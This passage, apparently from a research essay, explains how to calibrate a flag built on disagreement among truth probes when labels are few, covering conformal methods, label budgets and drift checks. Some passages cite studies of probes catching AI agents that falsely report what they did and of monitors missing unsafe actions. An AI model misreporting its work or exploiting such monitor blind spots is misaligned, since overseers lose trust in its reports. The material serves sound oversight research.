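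Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one requires more labels, because each attempt is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. The selection with guaranteed risk procedure in Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) accounts for this. It sorts m labelled items by the classifier's confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the exact binomial limit on the error rate among accepted items is below the target, the next attempt accepts more items, and otherwise it accepts fewer. Halving the range each time takes about log₂ m attempts, and the procedure divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among them. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same binomial limit to answers from language models.

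With 128 labels there are seven attempts, each with a failure probability of 5%/7, or about 0.7%. A threshold then needs 97 accepted items without an error, instead of 59, to support an error rate below 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv had plenty of labels for this, with about 5,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10. For a 2% target error rate at 99.9% confidence, their classifier answered 85% of new images and was wrong on 1.5% of those.

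With a few dozen labels, it is better to try only one threshold. It can be set on unlabelled items so that it flags as many as people have time to review, which leaves all the labels for checking it. Another option is to list several thresholds in advance, from the one that flags the most items to the one that flags the fewest, and test them in that order on the same labels. Each test can use the full δ if testing stops at the first failure.

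### What conformal methods add

Conformal methods need fewer labels, but they control the false-alarm rate only on average. Suppose the flag fires when an item's score is above the highest score among 19 labelled correct items. A new correct item of the same kind is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it scores highest one time in 20. The false-alarm rate is therefore 5% on average, with 19 items instead of 59. But that average is taken over all the sets of 19 that could have been drawn, and the true rate exceeds 5% for 38% of them.

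The argument requires the labelled items and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This holds if the labelled items are a random sample of the pool where the flag will be used. It generally fails if they are the easy items, or if they are this year's questions and the threshold is used on next year's. Gao notes that the umbrella algorithm's statement about the probability of exceeding the target also requires the items to be independent.

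Conformal methods can also limit the wrong answers that go unflagged, which can be counted in two ways. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes the expected harm per item received from the expected harm per answer used. In the example at the start of this section, 40 wrong answers go unflagged, which is 4% of the 1,000 items and 4.5% of the 895 unflagged ones. The first measure suits a fixed limit on the total number of errors, while the second is better if every answer people use has to be reliable.

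The error rate per item received is easier to control, because a stricter flag can only lower it. For each threshold, one counts the wrong answers below it among the n labelled items, adds one and divides by n + 1. Choosing the loosest threshold where the result is at most 5% keeps the expected error rate at most 5%, and 19 labels can be enough.

The error rate among unflagged answers can rise or fall as the threshold rises, because each newly accepted answer may be right or wrong. This makes searching for a good threshold misleading. Suppose 10% of reported answers are wrong and the disagreement score contains no information about which ones. The true error rate is then 10% at every threshold, but a search for any threshold that accepts at least 20 answers with an observed error rate of at most 5% will succeed at least 39% of the time.

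*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) links the damage to how far the threshold moves when one labelled item is removed. If the threshold typically moves by one rank, then with 100 labels and a 5% target the formula adds an allowance of about 1.9 percentage points. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that the allowance must be divided by the share of items accepted, so it doubles if the flag fires on half the items. The paper also gives an exact counterexample to an earlier rule that picked the loosest threshold at which the labelled data met the target.

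The method from Wang and colleagues starts with a threshold already known to be safe and extends it a little. It controls the expected error rate among accepted answers, but the extension is tiny when labels are scarce. Suppose there are 500 labelled items, the target error rate is 5%, and the safe threshold accepts half of all items with an error rate of 3%. One of their two formulas then allows the threshold to move past only two more labelled items.

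Another approach, from *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), ranks a new item's uncertainty among those of labelled items that the model got wrong. If there are nine known errors and the new item is more certain than all of them, its p-value is at most 1/10. A standard correction for multiple tests then determines which answers in the batch to accept. On hard maths problems with a target error rate of 5%, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for a competing method. When applied to truth probes, the method will accept few answers if the candidates agree on several of the known errors (a gap near zero), because even a unanimous new answer won't stand out from them.

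Bai and Jin use a related approach that can also weight some wrong answers more heavily than others, which suits a flag if some mistakes matter far more. Their guarantees hold for finite samples and require only exchangeability.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) explain in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that choosing which items to accept can break exchangeability. If only the labelled items set the threshold, the accepted ones have influenced their own selection and the new item has not. They therefore include the new item's score when calculating the percentile that decides which items to accept. This requires recalculating the percentile for every new item, although they also offer a faster version with a different guarantee.

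With a few dozen labels, these methods are most useful for limiting the average total number of errors that get past the flag. If one threshold will be used for months, the exact binomial limit seems the better choice, because that threshold can be bad even when the average over possible thresholds is good.

### Coarse thresholds and steep trade-offs

All of these methods need an adjustable threshold, which some measures of disagreement barely provide. The sign rule has no threshold to adjust, so labels can only show how many false alarms it causes. If there are too many, the only remedy is to change the candidates. Vote shares allow only a few thresholds. In the earlier example of ten candidates with independent 5% error rates, requiring three dissenters instead of two cuts the flag rate from about 9% to 1%. Someone who can tolerate 5% has to use the stricter setting and miss items with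 exactly two dissenters. A probability gap can take any value, so its threshold can be set between any two labelled items.

The umbrella algorithm remains valid with tied scores, which are common with vote shares, as long as the flag fires only *above* the threshold. Ties then make the true false-alarm rate lower than the calculated one. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives another bound that allows ties. With confidence 1 − δ, the true rate above an observed percentile exceeds the nominal rate by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of labelled safe items. This bound is much looser than the umbrella algorithm's. Even with the threshold at the highest score, it requires 738 items to support a 5% rate with 95% confidence.

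Fine control of the threshold matters because a small change can greatly affect how many errors the flag catches. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AgentDecept*, a benchmark that puts AI agents under pressure during everyday tasks and checks whether they report truthfully on what they did. The researchers replayed the agents' runs through a smaller model and trained probes on its activations. One probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, which suggests an excellent detector.

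| False-positive rate per neutral turn | Runs with false claims caught, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

The table gives the false-positive rate per turn but the detection rate per run, and a run averages about 16 turns. If false positives were independent, a 2% rate per turn would set off the alarm in about 28% of runs with nothing to find. The detection rates are also rough because they come from only 37 positive runs.

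Still, the steepness is a problem for anyone with few labels. With the minimum 59 correct items, the umbrella algorithm's true false-alarm rate is between 0.1% and 5% nine times out of ten. Over a similar range, the *AgentDecept* probe goes from catching less than a fifth of the false claims to catching all of them. Two teams using the same procedure on different random samples could end up with flags that catch very different shares of false claims, even though both have a valid guarantee on false alarms.

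A probe can rank cases well and still catch nothing at a strict threshold. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual runs, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action. Testing the chosen threshold on some known errors is therefore worthwhile, even if there are too few to estimate the miss rate well.

### Questions that people can't check

The main objection is that people can only label questions they can check, but they want the flag for questions they can't. Easy questions aren't a random sample of hard ones, so the two aren't exchangeable. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which uses similar guarantees to decide when a model should stop reasoning, says that distribution shift "tends to break all guarantees". Gao measured a mild case on the AgentDojo benchmark. The threshold's false-alarm rate had a 95% upper limit of 8.9%, but the rate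 on the test set was 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

Of the three rates, the share flagged needs no labels, so one can set it directly on the hard questions. The share flagged also still bounds the false-alarm rate, although the umbrella algorithm's tighter bound no longer holds. If the flag fires on 12% of hard questions and at least half of the reported answers to them are right, the false-alarm rate is at most 24%.

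A threshold set at the largest gap among correct answers to easy questions could fail badly on hard ones. Suppose the largest gap among 59 such answers is 0.30. On hard questions, one probe may be confident and the other unsure about many correct answers, which gives a gap of about 0.47. Nearly all of these answers would be falsely flagged because their gaps are above the threshold. If the largest gap on easy questions had been 0.50, none of them would be flagged.

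The limit on errors among unflagged answers has no such fallback. If all the candidates share a mistake about a class of hard questions, their scores and the labels on easy questions look the same as if the candidates were all right. No calculation based on those scores and labels can detect the mistake, so the 59 or 299 error-free checks provide no evidence about the hard questions without a further assumption. The useful assumption here is that the set contains the right candidate, because the resulting guarantee covers both easy and hard questions. Protection against errors on questions that people can't check therefore depends on the choice of candidates, and calibration mostly determines how much work the flag creates.

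A flag can raise the error rate among the answers it leaves unflagged. *Conformal Thinking* shows that this happens when a filter removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose 10% of answers to hard questions are wrong, mostly because of mistakes that all the candidates share, and the candidates disagree on many correct answers. If the flag fires on 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the error rate among unflagged answers rises from 10% to 12.5%.

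### Mistakes in the labels

People also make more labelling mistakes on cases near the limit of what they can check. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) examines how such mistakes affect the umbrella algorithm. In one of its examples, ordinary cases have normally distributed scores and the cases to detect score two standard deviations higher. With clean labels and plenty of data, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 64% of the cases to detect. If 15% of the cases labelled as ordinary really belong to the other group, the threshold rises. The true false-alarm rate then falls to 0.6%, so the guarantee still holds, but the detector catches only 30% of the cases it should.

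Yao and colleagues offer a correction that recovers some of the lost detection. It requires a guaranteed lower bound on the amount of label noise. Unbiased estimates did not preserve the guarantee, because they are too high about half the time.

Their model assumes that mislabelled cases are a random sample of their true class. With truth probes, labelling mistakes are more likely to follow human misconceptions, which does more harm. Suppose people believe a false claim, most of the candidates score it as true, and the right candidate scores it as false. The item enters the sample as a "correct" answer with a large gap and raises the threshold, so the flag misses the kind of disagreement it should catch. When the threshold is the highest of 59 scores, one such item is enough to cause this. If 3% of the answers that people label as correct are wrong, a sample of 59 has an 83% chance of containing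 at least one wrong answer.

Label mistakes also distort the limit on unflagged errors, but here they can make it too low. If people wrongly approve 1% of unflagged answers, the true error rate can be a full percentage point above the measured rate, so it makes little sense to check 299 items to claim "below 1%".

### Partial remedies

One response is to give more weight to labelled items that resemble the hard questions. Bai and Jin extend their method to covariate shift, where the mix of questions changes but the chance of an error on any given kind of question stays the same. Uneven weights make the labelled set less informative. If 10 of 100 labelled items resemble the hard questions and carry 90% of the weight, the 100 labels provide about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't help if no labelled item resembles the hard questions. The assumption that error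 rates stay the same is also doubtful, since questions that people can't check may differ from checkable ones in how often the probes are wrong together.

A more direct check is to simulate the shift with questions whose answers are known. One group sets the threshold using only questions that non-experts can check, and a second group tests it on questions that only experts can check. Models with deliberate errors, like those of Mallen and colleagues, allow the same test at a larger scale. If a threshold with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate gives 15% in several of these tests, 15% is the better figure to plan with. Forecasts and other questions that couldn't be checked at first but later received a firm answer are especially useful because nobody had to simulate the difficulty.

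The share of questions flagged can also serve as a warning. If the flag fires on 5% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, the scores have shifted and the guarantees from the easy questions no longer apply. This check needs no labels, but an unchanged share doesn't show that the threshold is still sound, because mistakes that all the probes make together don't change how often the flag fires.

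It therefore seems best to use unlabelled hard questions to set a threshold that flags about as many items as people can review. The labels seem better used to test the flag than to certify it. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm and people can't check a sample of unflagged answers, the absence of a flag is not enough reason to act on an answer.

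## Dividing a small label budget among the steps

Four steps need trusted labels: orienting the candidates, deciding which ones keep a vote, setting the threshold, and auditing the unflagged answers. Using the same labels for every step makes the flag look better than it is. Thousands of labels would be enough to give each step plenty of its own, but with only 150 it is tempting to reuse them all.

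The following discussion uses an invented example. A team has six candidate probes, a pool of 1,000 unlabelled items similar to those the flag will be used on, and enough expert time to check 150 of them. The probes' majority answer is right on about 85% of the items. Nobody seems to have published a label budget for a flag on truth probes, so the plan below combines results from statistics and from work on choosing between classifiers.

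### What reuse does to the numbers

Suppose the team tries six versions of the flag, with different pruning rules and thresholds, and checks 30 unflagged answers from each. Suppose also that the true error rate among unflagged answers is 10% for every version. A single version's sample would contain three errors on average. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the six would average only 1.1, an apparent error rate of 3.7%. The chance of finding no errors rises from 4% for one version to 23% for the best of six. On fresh labels, the winner's error rate would average 10%.

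Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and they call the practice that causes it double dipping. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated 90% confidence intervals for whichever candidate scored highest. Fewer than 1% of the intervals contained the winner's true value when the candidates did not really differ, compared with 89% when the differences were large. Reusing labels therefore does most harm when the candidates are hard to tell apart, which is normal with few labels. In another simulation, widening the intervals to allow for the number of candidates raised the share containing the true value to 98% overall, but only to about 81% in the runs where the wrong candidate had won.

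Thresholds have the same problem. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) discusses choosing a model and calibrating it on the same held-out labels. For six candidates, a bound quoted in the paper allows the calibrated coverage to fall short by up to 17 percentage points with 59 labels and 2 points with 5,000. The actual loss can be far smaller. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) measured a shortfall of only 0.24 points from reuse, though with 174 calibration examples per class.

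The simplest remedy is to split the labels among the steps. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, prove that a chain of calibration steps keeps its guarantee if each step has fresh labels. Each step's scores may depend on the results of earlier steps, but not on its own labels or those of later steps. So the team can use the pruning labels to design the disagreement score, but can't prune again after seeing the threshold labels.

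If earlier labels have already changed the scores, reusing them can, in the worst case, raise the conformal threshold by one rank per reused label. Suppose the team wants an average false-alarm rate of 5% and has 59 fresh correct answers. The threshold can then leave two of them above it. If the team adds 25 correct answers left over from pruning, the worst case still allows only two of the 84 above the threshold, so the extra labels don't help.

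Another remedy is to list every version of the flag before looking at any label, then set error limits that hold for all of them at once. *ShiftGuard* (2026) does this for image classifiers. In the invented case, no errors in 30 would support an error rate below about 10% for one version, but only below about 15% for the best of six. Liang and colleagues avoid both splitting the labels and loosening the error limit by repeating the selection with each new item included, but this leaves no single threshold to write down and audit.

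### Aiming labels at disagreements

In a random sample, most labels fall on items where the candidates agree. These labels don't show which candidate is more accurate, because the candidates are all right or all wrong together. When two candidates differ on a true-or-false item, exactly one is right, so each label there favors one over the other. In the earlier comparison, where probes with 80% and 75% accuracy disagreed on 15% of items, the team would need about 470 random labels. Only about 70 of those would fall on items where the probes differ, and labelling just those 70 gives the same comparison.

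Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built an early method, DivDis, on this idea. They trained a network with two output heads that both fitted the training labels but made nearly independent predictions on unlabelled items from a new setting. Rewarding disagreement alone could have produced two heads that used the same feature but gave opposite predictions. They then sorted the unlabelled items by the gap between the two heads' predicted probabilities and labelled those with the largest gaps. Sixteen labels were enough to recover the better head. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, and during training the digit always matched the vehicle. A single label chosen by this method identified the head that had learned the vehicles, while random labelling worked with 32.

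Those heads differed a great deal by design. With random labels, Lee and colleagues show that

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the best head's lead over the second best. For six candidates and a 5% chance of error, that is 44 labels if the lead is 50 percentage points and almost 4,400 if it is five. A few labels can separate probes that track different things, but not two probes of similar quality.

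HyRe, the later method from Lee and colleagues, reweights the heads instead of picking one. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) adds a model of each classifier's typical mistakes. Its method, CODA, uses the classifiers' consensus as a first guess at the labels, then selects the item whose label should reveal most about which classifier is best. On more than half of 26 tasks, it found a classifier within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. But on two yes-or-no tasks with unbalanced classes it did much worse than random labelling, and on one of them it came to rank a classifier that always gave the same answer as the best. Truth probes also give yes-or-no answers, often on unbalanced questions, and a method that starts from the consensus is initially biased against a correct minority of probes.

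Labelling only the items on which probes disagree can help with pruning, but it can't show which disagreement measure works best. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared sets of classifiers under 108 conditions. Labelling every item on which any two classifiers differed, about 21% of the items on average, was always enough to identify the most accurate classifier, but never enough to identify the one best at ranking its errors among its least confident answers, because that also depends on errors the classifiers share. The same limit applies to disagreement measures, because a disagreement flag has to rank items in a similar way.

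Human labels favour a probe that tracks human opinion over one that tracks truth. Targeting labels at disagreements also makes this bias worse, because the items on which those two probes differ most will include many where people are mistaken or can't tell. Checkers therefore need the option to answer "can't tell", and no candidate should be removed from the vote because of verdicts that rest on opinion.

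### Why targeted labels need weights

Suppose the six candidates are far apart on 200 of the 1,000 items and close together on the other 800. After pruning, the team has 100 labels left and uses 80 of them on those 200 items.

| | Items in the pool | Correct in the pool | Labels | Correct in the sample | Items each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 200 | 90 | 80 | 36 | 2.5 |
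| Other | 800 | 760 | 20 | 19 | 40 |

The reported answer is wrong on 45 of the 100 labelled items, so its unweighted error rate is three times the true rate of 15%. A threshold with three of the sample's 55 correct answers above it has an unweighted false-alarm rate of about 5%, but the true rate is less than 1%, because all three are disputed items and represent only 7.5 of the 850 correct answers in the pool. The threshold could come down until 17 disputed correct answers were above it before the true false-alarm rate reached 5%. Without weights, the flag would fire far too rarely and miss errors it could have caught.

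Counting each label as the number of items it stands for removes the bias. The estimated number of errors is then 44 × 2.5 + 1 × 40 = 150, as it should be. When people choose items one at a time, the probabilities change after each draw, and the weights have to allow for that. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) introduced a suitable formula, called LURE, which *Active Testing* (2021) applied to measuring a model's error rate and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) took to language models. If the pool has N items and the budget is M labels, the mth label gets the weight

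V = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)Q) − 1],

where Q is the probability with which the procedure picked that item from those remaining. If every remaining item is equally likely, V is 1 and the estimate is a plain average. With 100 labels from 1,000 items, a first item that was four times as likely as average to be picked gets a weight of 0.32, and one that was a quarter as likely gets 3.7.

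This only works if every item has some chance of selection. DivDis labels only the items with the largest gaps, so no weighting can make its labels represent the whole pool. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, avoid this problem by mixing a little uniform sampling into their targeted sampling. They also use easily obtained predictions for the whole pool, which could come from another model, to make the estimate less noisy without letting errors in the predictions bias it.

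*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that weights add variance. In the table, each sampled error among the "other" items counts as 40 errors. A sample of 20 such items contains no error 36% of the time, and the estimate then falls from 150 errors to about 110. The candidates agree on the errors in this group, so the flag can't catch them, and they are the most important ones for the audit to find.

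The umbrella algorithm's counts also assume equally weighted labels. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, offer a method that accepts unequal ones. Each possible threshold starts with a stake of 1, and every new item multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(θ − L·r/q).

Here θ is the highest acceptable share of items on which a wrong answer gets through, and r is 1 if this threshold would let one through and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if people label the item and 0 if they don't, q is the probability that they label it, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed in advance. The team starts from the strictest threshold and can loosen the flag one threshold at a time, as long as the stake for each has reached 20. This gives 95% confidence no matter how often the team looks at the results. If people label everything, θ is 5% and λ is as large as allowed,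 a threshold passes after 59 items without an error, but a single error permanently reduces its stake to zero. With a smaller bet, an error doesn't reduce the stake to zero, but the threshold needs more labels to pass.

Weighting each label by 1/q, where q is the item's chance of being labeled, suits a flag already in use. People review every flagged item anyway, so those labels have a q of 1 and show what a looser threshold would let through. If people also check a random 5% of unflagged items, each of those labels gets a weight of 20. Without that random check, there would be no labels for unflagged items, and weighting could not correct for the gap.

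### Spending the 150 labels

With so few labels, it seems best to target only the pruning step and keep the threshold and audit samples random.

| Step | Labels | Where they come from | What they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orient the probes and remove guessers | 30 | Random items from the pool | A floor of 20 correct out of 30 |
| Check the probe that most often dissents alone | 20 | Random items from its lone dissents | Keeping or removing that probe |
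| Set the threshold | 70 | New random items from the pool | A false-alarm rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Audit | 30 | New random unflagged items | An error rate below about 10%, if there are no errors |

The accuracy floor passes 5% of probes that guess at random and fails under 3% of those that are 80% accurate. If the team also uses the 30 labels to orient each probe separately, a guessing probe passes 10% of the time, because flipping a probe that gets only ten right makes it get 20 right. Aligning the probes by their correlations first avoids this small bias from using the same labels twice. The team can use the sole-dissenter count, which needs no labels, to decide where to use the next 20 labels.

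At 85% accuracy, 70 labels yield 59.5 correct answers on average, just over the 59 that the umbrella algorithm requires. About a third of the time they yield fewer than 59, and the team can then keep drawing random items until it has enough. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because the decision to continue doesn't depend on the disagreement scores. The threshold is the highest score among the 59, so none of them can raise a flag, and their lack of flags is not evidence that the flag works well. The 11 or so wrong answers in the same batch weren't used to set the threshold, so the team can use them to estimate the miss rate. But if the flag catches six of the 11, the true share it catches could be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

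For the audit, the team draws 30 unflagged items that it has not labelled before. If it finds no errors, it can rule out only error rates above about 10%, and if it finds one, that limit rises to about 15%. Finding no errors would still be good evidence that the flag helps find wrong answers, because if the unflagged answers were wrong as often as the rest, all 30 would be right less than 1% of the time.

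*On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a similar trade-off, between fitting a model well and calibrating it accurately. The audit is the weakest part of this plan, so any spare labels should go to it. The shortcut based on Yu and colleagues' work could free most of the 70 labels. With 100 random items, setting the threshold would take only about two checks, if the team is sure that at least 59 of the reported answers are right. The team would lose its estimate of the miss rate but have nearly 100 labels for the audit. If the audit found no errors, that would support an error rate below about 3%.

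### Signs of trouble in use

Most of the useful warning signs need few labels or none. The flag rate is the easiest to track. If the flag normally fires on 10% of 1,000 items a week, the rate should stay between about 8% and 12% in 19 weeks out of 20 when only chance is moving it. A fall deserves as much attention as a rise, because the candidate probes may have started making the same mistakes.

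It also helps to log which probes disagree with the others on each flagged item and how the item is worded. If negated statements make up 10% of the items but 40% of the flags, the disagreement probably comes from the negation rather than the facts. Rewriting some of those flagged statements without the negation, and reversing the expected answers, would test this without new labels.

| Sign | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
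|---|---|---|
| The flag rate drifts | The questions or the language model have changed | Cut-offs and scales first, then the threshold |
| One probe causes most of the flags | Its cut-off has moved, or it alone tracks something the others miss | Its cut-off, then pruning, with labels from its lone dissents |
| Flags cluster by wording or style | A probe's orientation or cut-off depends on the wording | The common scale, with labels for each kind of wording |
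| Reviewers find nearly every flagged answer correct | The threshold is too low, or there are too many noisy candidates | The number of candidates, then the threshold |
| The audit finds errors on which all the candidates agree | The candidates share a mistake, or the right one is missing | The search for candidates |
| The share of "true" answers jumps but the flag rate doesn't | All the probes have shifted or reversed together | The shared orientation and the base rate |

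Most of these repairs change the disagreement scores, so the old threshold and audit no longer apply. A team that has used all 150 labels can still set a new threshold based on the share of items it has time to review, but it will need new labels to audit the result.
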